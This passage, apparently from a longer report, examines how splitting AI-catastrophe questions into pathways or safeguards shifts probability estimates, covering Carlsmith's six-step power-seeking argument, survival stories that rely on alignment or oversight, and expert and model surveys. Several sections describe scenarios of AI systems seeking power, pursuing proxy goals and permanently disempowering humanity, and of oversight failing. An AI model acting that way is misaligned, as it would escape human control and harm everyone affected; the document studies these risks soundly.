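Separate judgements can also add up to too little, which psychologists call *superadditivity*. In *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) asked about matters on which people had almost no evidence. For example, they told people that gasoline and alcohol freeze at different temperatures and asked how likely it was that gasoline's freezing point was higher. In other questions, they asked how likely it was that alcohol's was higher. One of the two must be true, but the average answers added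 up to less than 100%.

People seem to have given a low number because they knew of little evidence for the option they were judging, without considering that they had equally little for the other. This contradicts the support formula, in which the judgements of two complementary events always add up to 100%. It also differs from Redelmeier and colleagues' heart-attack case, in which medical students knew enough that their judgements of survival and death added up to 99%. Members of the public who judge obscure technical pathways may more closely resemble the people guessing about gasoline.

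### Averaging instead of adding

The probability that at least one of two events happens can't be lower than the probability of either one. Many people break this rule when they rank events. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, asked 105 law-office clients, students and university staff to rank events from most to least likely. One set included "US car makers raise their average prices by at least $25", "the Detroit Tigers finish with a better record than the Cleveland Indians", and a statement that one or the other would happen. In every version, more than half of the participants ranked the "or" statement below at least one of its parts.

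In a second study, with 174 students in Ohio, this happened more than 80% of the time. Some students saw the wording "A or B, or both", in case the others took "or" to exclude both events happening, but this made no reliable difference.

Carlson and Yates proposed that people average the two likelihoods:

λ(A or B) = w₁λ(A) + w₂λ(B), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Here λ is how likely an event seems, and the weights lie between 0 and 1. "A or B" therefore always seems more likely than one of its parts and less likely than the other, unless A and B seem equally likely. This ranking was the most common in eight of nine comparisons. In one problem, which paired a Syrian–Israeli peace treaty with a television show's ratings, 78% of the students who considered one event likely and the other unlikely ranked "A or B" in the middle.

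Suppose someone gives AI misuse a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe and loss of control a 2% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe must be 6% or more, but averaging the two with equal weights gives 4%. Adding a third pathway with a 0.1% chance lowers the average to 2.7%, though the true combined chance cannot fall. Someone who averages would therefore judge the whole risk to be smaller each time an author added a far-fetched pathway for completeness.

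These error rates are weaker evidence about lists of AI pathways than they seem. The paired events were unrelated, whereas pathways lead to the same outcome, and people ranked the events without giving numbers. Carlson and Yates also cite two earlier studies that found many such errors and three that found few. Averaging probably matters most when people form a quick impression of a list, and least when they write a number beside each entry and can see that the total is lower than one of those numbers.

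### Listing the ways to stay safe

Doubling only the support for safety cut the invented reader's estimate from 5% to 2.6%. Doubling the support for catastrophe as well gives 4/(4 + 76), which restores the 5%. In general, if the wording multiplies support for catastrophe by a and support for safety by b, the odds of catastrophe change by a factor of a/b. A question that doubles support for catastrophe but triples support for safety gives 4/(4 + 114), or 3.4%, even though it describes the dangers in more detail than the packed question does.

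Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, unpack the safe side of the AI question. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
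- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Any one of the four is enough for humanity to survive, so catastrophe requires all of them to fail. The philosophers estimate the chance that the first fails, then the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on, and multiply the four numbers. They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives if any of them lands heads.

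They didn't survey anyone. They made up several kinds of judge and calculated what each would have to believe:

| Imagined judge | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
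| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail. For example, the alignment fan's result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

Two of their other figures don't follow from this method. They give a "hesitant pessimist", who puts every story between 5% and 25%, a range of roughly 24% to 81% for destruction, but the lower end should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. They also state that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. That ratio applies to destruction, which the optimist considers 6,561 times less likely. Their estimates of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three. Neither error affects the main argument.

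From these profiles, Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They reason that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must also give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the total below 5%, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. They consider this a lot of confidence to require. They use a list of safe outcomes to argue that the danger is considerable, with the aim of making sceptics defend particular routes to survival.

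The format itself, however, lowers the estimate, because it multiplies together the chances that each survival story fails. A judge who gives each of the four stories a modest 68% arrives at about a 1% chance of destruction. A moderate optimist, who gives each story 50%, arrives at 6.25%, and a fifth story at 50% would lower that to 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that they left out "other survival stories". If the moderate optimist gave that residual category a 20% chance, the result would fall from 6.25% to exactly 5%, the paper's chosen threshold.

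The conclusion is hard to avoid because each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Oversight, for example, has to control systems that are extremely powerful and have dangerous goals. Someone who gives it a 50% chance because it sounds about as promising as the other safeguards has probably forgotten that condition.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the most influential all-of chain for AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with the wrong objectives gain power and people permanently lose control. The systems in question, "APS systems", outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works in the real world. Carlsmith gave each step a probability on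 the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
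| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. The two 40% steps account for most of the reduction. On step 3, he thought that developers might train most power-seeking out of their systems and that testing would catch many of the remaining problems. On step 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering everyone, though a world that had already allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

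Small changes in the probability of each step can greatly change the total. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 70% give 12%, so being ten points less sure of each step more than halves the estimated risk. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were salient. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, without new numbers for the six steps.

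The first two steps concern whether anyone can build such systems and will want to. A reader in late 2026 who treats both as settled and keeps the other four numbers gets 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or just under 10%. But those four numbers might need to change. If capable systems arrived decades before 2070, researchers have had less time to make them safe, which might make step 3 more likely.

Splitting a risk into a chain of steps doesn't always lower people's estimates. The analysts in Istanbul gave the Poland story a higher probability than its ending alone, but they gave one number for the whole story. Carlsmith gave a number for each step and multiplied them, so each uncertain step lowered the final estimate even if it made the story more believable. The same scenario could plausibly seem more likely when told as a story and less likely when presented as a calculation.

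Carlsmith tried to check whether the format affected his estimate by rewriting the argument in three steps. He kept the 65% chance that APS systems become feasible, and gave a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build and a 20% chance that deployed systems then cause an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate. In other versions, he estimated the chance that each step would *not* happen, which implied about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

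These checks are weak evidence that the format made no difference. Carlsmith had deliberately made the numbers consistent and acknowledged that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. A better test would give the short and long versions to different people who had seen neither.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that breaking almost any event into many stages can make it look improbable. He calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The AI Alignment Forum entry *Multiple stage fallacy* describes in detail his main example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at an overall chance of at most 2%.

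By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two. The entry accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people, but argues that someone who had seen him pass four stages should no longer have given him 50% at each of the others.

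Part of the objection is that people judge the steps as if they were independent. Suppose half of all candidates are strong and pass each stage 90% of the time, and the other half are weak and pass each stage 10% of the time. An observer who can't tell them apart gives an unknown candidate a 50% chance at any one stage, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The true chance of passing all six is about 27%, because a strong candidate passes them all 53% of the time. Once a candidate has passed the first stage, its chance of passing the second rises from 50% to 82%.

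Carlsmith's numbers are conditional, so the objection doesn't apply to his arithmetic. Yudkowsky would reply that people can write "given the earlier steps" and still fail to imagine how different the world would look if those steps had happened. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that companies deploy dangerous systems and that regulators don't stop them, which would be a reason to raise the probability of step 5. Carlsmith concedes that people may not adjust enough for this.

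People also avoid probabilities close to 100%. Someone who believes that each of six steps is 95% likely should arrive at a combined probability of 74%. If they write 80% for each step out of modesty, they arrive at 26%. Understating each extra step lowers the result further, and Yudkowsky warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more steps.

A chain also omits other ways of reaching the same end. Carlsmith names several, such as a company deploying a dangerous system by accident, or researchers building one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and suggests adding a percentage point or two. The estimate excludes catastrophes caused by misuse.

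Yudkowsky concluded that the method was "doomed" and recommended against using it, which goes further than the evidence supports. Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk blog, 2016) that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of failure. One was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that *cryonics*, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work, and nobody yet knows whether that estimate was wrong.

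Kaufman made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no alternative route with a meaningful chance. But Kaufman admitted that it was hard to truly imagine those steps had happened, and that the first version had so many "other" categories that the probability of failure for "other reasons" came to 75%. Yudkowsky still considered a corrected version an "unpacking" trick that manipulated people's biases.

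Kaufman also defended the method with the example of a sales funnel. Companies often estimate what share of people will complete each step toward a purchase and multiply the results, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the final share directly. This is a fair argument for splitting up a question, but companies can usually learn from many past customers at every step. Most of Carlsmith's steps have no past cases, so a judge has to rely on the kind of intuition that Yudkowsky distrusts.

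Carlsmith replies that someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe directly, or in two steps, may forget how many separate things have to go wrong. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes do require many things to happen. Carlsmith even thought it could be worth splitting his argument into more premises, to bring out conditions it might still leave unstated.

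The two biases work in opposite directions, so comparing the two methods on the same people would help. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) comes close. The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, to judge the six steps and the overall risk. Their median estimate of the overall risk was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the six steps gives about 0.2%.

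The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but it could arise without any forecaster making a mistake, because the median of many people's products can differ from the product of their medians even if each person's numbers are consistent. Good Judgment also asked the forecasters whether multiplying their own figures gave a different answer from estimating the result directly, and their individual answers are better evidence than the group medians.

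Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, connects Yudkowsky's point to the older claim that people wrongly fail to multiply the probabilities along a chain of independent events, and thinks it may help explain that failure. In everyday life, someone who has passed five stages usually has a better than average chance at the sixth, so not multiplying could be a sensible habit in most situations and wrong only when the events are independent.

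### Is disaster the chain, or is safety?

Some of Carlsmith's critics think a chain of conditions must hold for humanity to avoid catastrophe, rather than for catastrophe to happen. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, who leads MIRI and posts as So8res (2022), argues that most possible futures with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, end in ruin. He thinks humanity can avoid ruin only by following a narrow and difficult course, and he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low".

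MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies similar reasoning to one part of the argument. It lists many advantages that AI could have over human scientists and engineers, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that any one of them could be enough for AI to outperform people quickly. This is a good reason to give that part a high probability, but it doesn't by itself show that AI would want to harm people or that people would fail to stop it.

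How a risk is split can matter more than the numbers people give. Suppose a person answers "80%" to six questions. If the questions are about steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, the implied chance of catastrophe is 26%. If they are about things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the implied chance of survival is 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. The same reluctance to give extreme answers lowers the judged risk in the first case and raises it in the second.

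*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises arguments like Soares's because readers who slightly overestimate the probability of each of many alternative routes to disaster end up with a very high total. For example, ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one happens. If the correct probability for each route is 2%, the total should be 18%.

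Soares therefore disagrees with Cappelen and colleagues about how the safeguards combine, as well as about probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues hold that any one of four safeguards would be enough for humanity to survive, while Soares treats survival as closer to depending on several things all going right. One way to compare the two views is to ask whether each proposed safeguard would be enough alone. A permanent technical plateau would be, because Cappelen and colleagues define it as ruling out AI powerful enough to destroy humanity through either misuse or loss of control.

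Oversight is a less secure entry on Cappelen and colleagues' list of ways to survive. Any one item on the list would be enough, but oversight has to work in every year of the few thousand they consider. If it had a 99.9% chance of working in any given year, and the years were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Carlsmith's chain also contains lists. Step 4 requires only that some deployed systems seek power and cause great damage, so each additional developer or system is another way for it to happen. A judge who thinks about one typical company will probably underestimate the probability of step 4, and a judge who thinks about one typical year of successful oversight will probably overestimate the chance that oversight will keep working.

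## Do estimates of AI catastrophe move when the question is split?

The closest thing to an unpacking experiment on AI catastrophe is part of a survey that the research group AI Impacts has repeated since 2016. AI Impacts contacts researchers who have recently published in leading machine-learning venues and randomly assigns them different wordings of the same question. In 2023, researchers asked about one particular route to catastrophe gave a higher median probability than those asked about all routes together.

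### A narrower question with a higher answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those invited. Each researcher saw one of three questions about extinction. The general wording asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control wording asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year wording added that time limit to the general question.

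| Wording | Researchers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause can't be more probable than one from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found among the analysts in Istanbul, who judged an outcome likelier when a cause was added. Adding a time limit also narrows the question but doesn't supply a cause, and with the time limit the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell, as it should.

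The doubled median makes the difference look larger than it was. People mostly answer such questions in round numbers, so answers cluster at 5% and 10%. In the general group, 47% gave an estimate of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the loss-of-control group. That difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. With groups of this size, a four-point gap would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference.

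Nobody contradicted themselves either, because no one answered both questions. This defence is limited, since random assignment should make the groups alike, and the Istanbul analysts also saw only one version each. But a researcher who saw both questions side by side might well have noticed the problem.

Some respondents to the loss-of-control question may also have taken "human inability to control" as given and judged how bad things would get once control had failed. Others may have counted the loss of control itself as the "disempowerment". Either reading would raise their estimates without any error about probability, so the result is probably weak evidence of a conjunction effect.

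AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods treats the similarity of these answers across wordings as a reason to trust the finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. It reasons that if the chance is 5% within 100 years, it is presumably at least 5% over all time. This is sound, but the same reasoning would put the general risk at 10% or more based on the loss-of-control wording, and the researchers who judged the general risk gave a median of 5%.

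### The newest wave

AI Impacts asked researchers the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the median for the general wording had risen to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 1,489 researchers gave a mean of 18.2%. About 51% of them put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same results in rounder numbers.

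The general median therefore doubled between the two waves. The mean barely moved from its 2023 value of 16.2%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the earlier survey. This supports the point about round numbers, because a small shift in opinion between years changed the median as much as the change of wording did within 2023.

The press reports give a median only for the general wording, so they don't show whether respondents still give a higher probability when the question specifies loss of control. If the median for the loss-of-control wording stayed at 10%, the apparent conjunction effect has gone. About 10% of the researchers invited to take the survey replied. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where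 the survey finds its participants.

### Two other splits in the same survey

Every respondent in 2023 also divided 100% probability among five outcomes for the future, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point.

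The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as for the general wording, but the mean was lower, at 9% against 16.2%. One would expect the five-outcome question to produce the higher mean, because it assumes very powerful AI and "extremely bad" should cover at least as much as extinction or permanent disempowerment. A pull towards equal shares would also have raised the answer, since an equal split gives each outcome 20%.

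Support theory offers an explanation for the lower estimate. Four of the five categories describe futures without the worst outcome, and naming them gives people more to weigh against it. Requiring the answers to add up to 100% probably also helped, because anyone who gave the worst outcome a higher probability had to give the other listed outcomes less. This comparison is one of the few pieces of evidence about AI in which listing the alternatives to catastrophe goes together with a lower estimate, though the two questions differ in enough other ways that the list may not be the whole cause.

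The survey contains a similar puzzle about jobs. Researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For all *occupations*, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. But before judging all occupations, respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

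Full automation requires every occupation on the list to be automatable, so thinking about the hardest cases could push the date back, just as multiplying the probabilities of required steps lowers the overall probability. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the newest wave the dates were still 56 years apart, at 2042 for tasks and 2098 for full automation.

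### Dividing a catastrophe that has already happened

The AI Impacts surveys name one pathway at most. A survey of 75 AI safety and governance researchers, carried out in August 2020 and published in 2021, named five. It told respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how probable it was that each scenario had been the one responsible:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
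- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future.
- A war between humans, which would not have been catastrophic without AI, destroys the future.
- Somebody intentionally misuses AI.

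The survey also included a residual category, "other scenarios". Some definitions excluded cases that belonged to another category. For example, misuse in a war that AI had made catastrophic counted only as war.

The medians for the five named scenarios fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The medians were similar mainly because strong disagreements among the researchers cancelled out, not because each researcher spread their probability evenly. Of the researchers, 96% gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more.

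The medians for the six scenarios add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although a consistent respondent's answers would add up to 100%. The median combined probability for the three scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals was 50%, but their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. Neither shortfall is evidence of superadditivity, because both can occur even when every respondent is consistent. Most respondents gave low probabilities to most scenarios and high probabilities to one or two, and a median doesn't reflect how high a minority's answers are. The means, which do, were all between 15% and 25%.

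The 20% for "other scenarios" is more surprising. Students and mechanics who saw shortened fault trees gave the residual category far too little, whereas these researchers gave it more than any scenario on the list. They were unusual because some of them had invented the listed scenarios and knew of others. Most of the other scenarios they described in their comments had no public write-up. Ordinary respondents may be able to think of fewer. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 machine-learning researchers how much concern eleven named AI scenarios deserved, and only 115 used the option to add one of their own.

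The 2020 survey can't show that naming pathways raises the total, because it asked respondents to assume that a catastrophe had happened. It does suggest that adding pathways to the list lowers the probability people give to the earlier ones. Some 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since their first year in the field, and most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. The survey report suggests that people may have come to expect one of the other scenarios to happen first, which would be a good reason to lower the estimate. All of these numbers are uncertain. The median respondent rated their confidence in their answers at 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

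### Eighteen risks above 10% and a total of 0.3%

Two expert studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 separate AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who judged a single AI catastrophe rather than separate risks, put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

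The total risk can't be lower than its largest part. Experts in the Delphi study put the most severe risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, so their total must be at least that high, about 70 times the panel's figure. Someone who knew only these two numbers might take the gap for an extreme case of subadditivity.

Most of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The panel's threshold was the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

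The panel's other answers show how much this matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the panel's survey of May and June 2026, experts also judged a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, supposing it happens, an even chance that it comes by 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying 62% by one quarter gives about 16% by 2031, some 50 times the same panel's figure for the larger catastrophe. (If the experts meant one in four as an outright probability, it would be 25%.)

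On the looser definition, the panel's estimate is in the same range as the Delphi estimates, but it still looks lower on a fair comparison. The panel's 16% covers every way that AI could do the damage, with a threshold of 50 deaths, while the Delphi experts' 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks, with a threshold of a million deaths. However, the Delphi experts could also count the collapse of democracy as a catastrophe, which the panel's question did not allow.

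At least three more differences push the Delphi figures up. The headline numbers are for a future in which nobody adds new AI safeguards, whereas the panel's experts could assume that governments and companies would react. Some of those experts wrote that smaller disasters would trigger protective rules before the worst happened. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the number of Delphi risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5.

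The two studies also differ in that Saeri and colleagues report the average of their experts' answers, while the Institute reports the median. A few people give very high answers to questions like these, which raises the average but has little effect on the median. Answers to the general wording in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%, so this choice could account for a difference of about a factor of three between the studies.

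The Delphi answer sheet may also have raised low estimates, since an equal split over its five levels of harm would put 20% on "catastrophic". If an expert believed the chance was 0.3% but drifted a fifth of the way towards equal shares, they would write 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.3%, or about 4.2%. That is close to the lowest figures in the study, in which all 24 risks stayed above 5% even with the mitigations. This is only an illustration, and a pull towards equal shares can't explain why the experts rated some risks so much higher than others.

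The choice of experts can affect estimates more than the choice of question. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups gave 32% and 1%. Changing the event raised the concerned group's answer by a factor of about one and a half and the sceptics' by about eight, while the two groups' answers differed by a factor of 30 to 170. At a public event at Harvard, a self-selected audience gave a median of about 50% on an adapted version of the general AI Impacts question.

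The Delphi study did not also ask for a single estimate of AI catastrophe as a whole, so it is unknown how much of the 70-fold gap comes from splitting the question. The gap is not evidence of an unpacking effect, because the other differences are large enough to account for it.

Public coverage mostly left out these distinctions. The University of Queensland (2026), where some of the Delphi team work, gave the full definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI acquires dangerous weapons capabilities or does harm on a scale that could kill millions. That sentence does not indicate that a purely financial loss could count.

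### When the answer format changes

The largest shift in any of these estimates came from changing how the question was asked, not from splitting it into pathways. In a survey of the public that accompanied its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

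The second version changed both the unit and the examples, so the comparison can't show which had more effect. Both probably helped. People asked for a percentage tend to think of 1% as very small, and few would type 0.000007%. The examples show what a really small probability looks like.

Grace and colleagues cite a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude in this research for laypeople's estimates of the risk from AI, and ask whether their own respondents might show a similar one. They think expertise and mathematical training may partly protect AI researchers from this effect. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes. If people wrote 5% only because they were unused to tiny numbers, we would expect those with more practice to give lower estimates.

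Neither point is a test. The obvious test would be to give machine-learning researchers the "1 in X" format, with and without the examples. Changes of format do affect AI researchers' answers. In the 2023 survey, half of them gave the probability that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which its arrival would have certain probabilities. The 50% point was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second.

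The answer format matters when a risk is split into pathways because its effect can add up across them. Suppose somebody thinks each of 24 risks has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but writes 1% each time because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. Their answers add up to 24%, compared with 1% if they had answered a single packed question. This would look like a very large unpacking effect, even though listing the risks hadn't changed their beliefs.

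Numbers that people have just read can have a similar influence. The organisers of the 2022 tournament gave its forecasters background material on AI that listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 ended up at 3%. A commentator suggested that the experts had stayed close to the 5% figure, which is possible, but the superforecasters had the same material and their median was 0.38%.

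### A dispute over three scenarios

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered a question that split AI progress by the end of 2030 into slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots could make coffee in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI would outdo any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

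A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two objections. One was that the list had no residual category. Respondents who expected much less progress than the slow scenario described had no option that fit, and the word "slow" invited them to treat an ambitious forecast as the minimum. An author of the Institute's report replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that *best matched* the future, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author called the short list a compromise, because a complete set of scenarios would have tired respondents and made their answers worse, and added that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already come true.

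The objection that the question lacked a "none of these" option holds whether or not the slow scenario was ambitious. An equal split across three options gives 33% each, and the reported figures could have drifted towards that. The reply is logically fair, because the "best matching" wording does make the list complete, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that respondents may not have treated it as complete.

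The other objection was more damaging. The question asked what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, which can differ from the probability of that scenario. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" would write 23%, whether they were sure of that figure or only thought it a reasonable guess, and would not have given the probability of rapid progress.

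The Institute's author argued that averaging experts' predictions of what other experts will say is a recognised way to elicit beliefs about things that are hard to settle objectively. The Institute still changed its report, which now describes the numbers as the share of the panel that experts expect to choose each scenario.

This matters for catastrophic risk because the Institute later asked for estimates conditional on the slow and rapid scenarios. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The chances by 2050 were 1% and 5%. The overall estimates, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, lie between the slow and rapid figures, as they should.

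If the disputed 2025 shares are treated as probabilities, moderate progress has a 49% chance. The overall figures then imply a risk under moderate progress of about 0.1% by 2030 and 1.2% by 2050. Both are also between the slow and rapid figures, so the parts could fit the total. This is a loose check, since it mixes medians with averages from a different year and treats the shares as probabilities, a reading the Institute gave up.

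### Do the AI models' forecasts add up?

In September 2026 the Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models themselves. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard, takes the median of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models forecast one that AI causes directly, and one from any cause:

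| By | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ahead | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.63% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 6.7% |

The forecasts pass this test because at every date the probability for AI is lower than the probability for any cause. The difference, roughly the risk from everything other than AI, grows as the period gets longer. The human panel's medians are lower but also consistent, with 2% for AI and 4.2% for any cause by 2050, and 5% and 10% by 2100.

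However, a split into AI and everything else is an easy test. A harder one would split AI catastrophe into pathways, which the dashboard doesn't do. It has separate forecasts for epidemics caused by people, cyber incidents and AI misalignment incidents, but these use much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Because they cover different events, these forecasts could add up to far more than the figure for an AI catastrophe without contradicting it.

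The models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 also vary widely, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so the median of the four could move noticeably when the Institute replaces one with a newer model.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how a much larger group, 241 models from 33 developers, answered the general AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human researchers. This doesn't conflict with the dashboard's 12.3% by 2100, because the two figures are for different events and neither event includes the other. Permanent disempowerment could happen without killing anyone, and an event that kills a tenth of humanity might not be permanent.

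Agreement among 241 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people would be, because developers train their models on much of the same text. That text includes many articles quoting 5% or 10% as the researchers' view, and some of the models may be repeating those figures.

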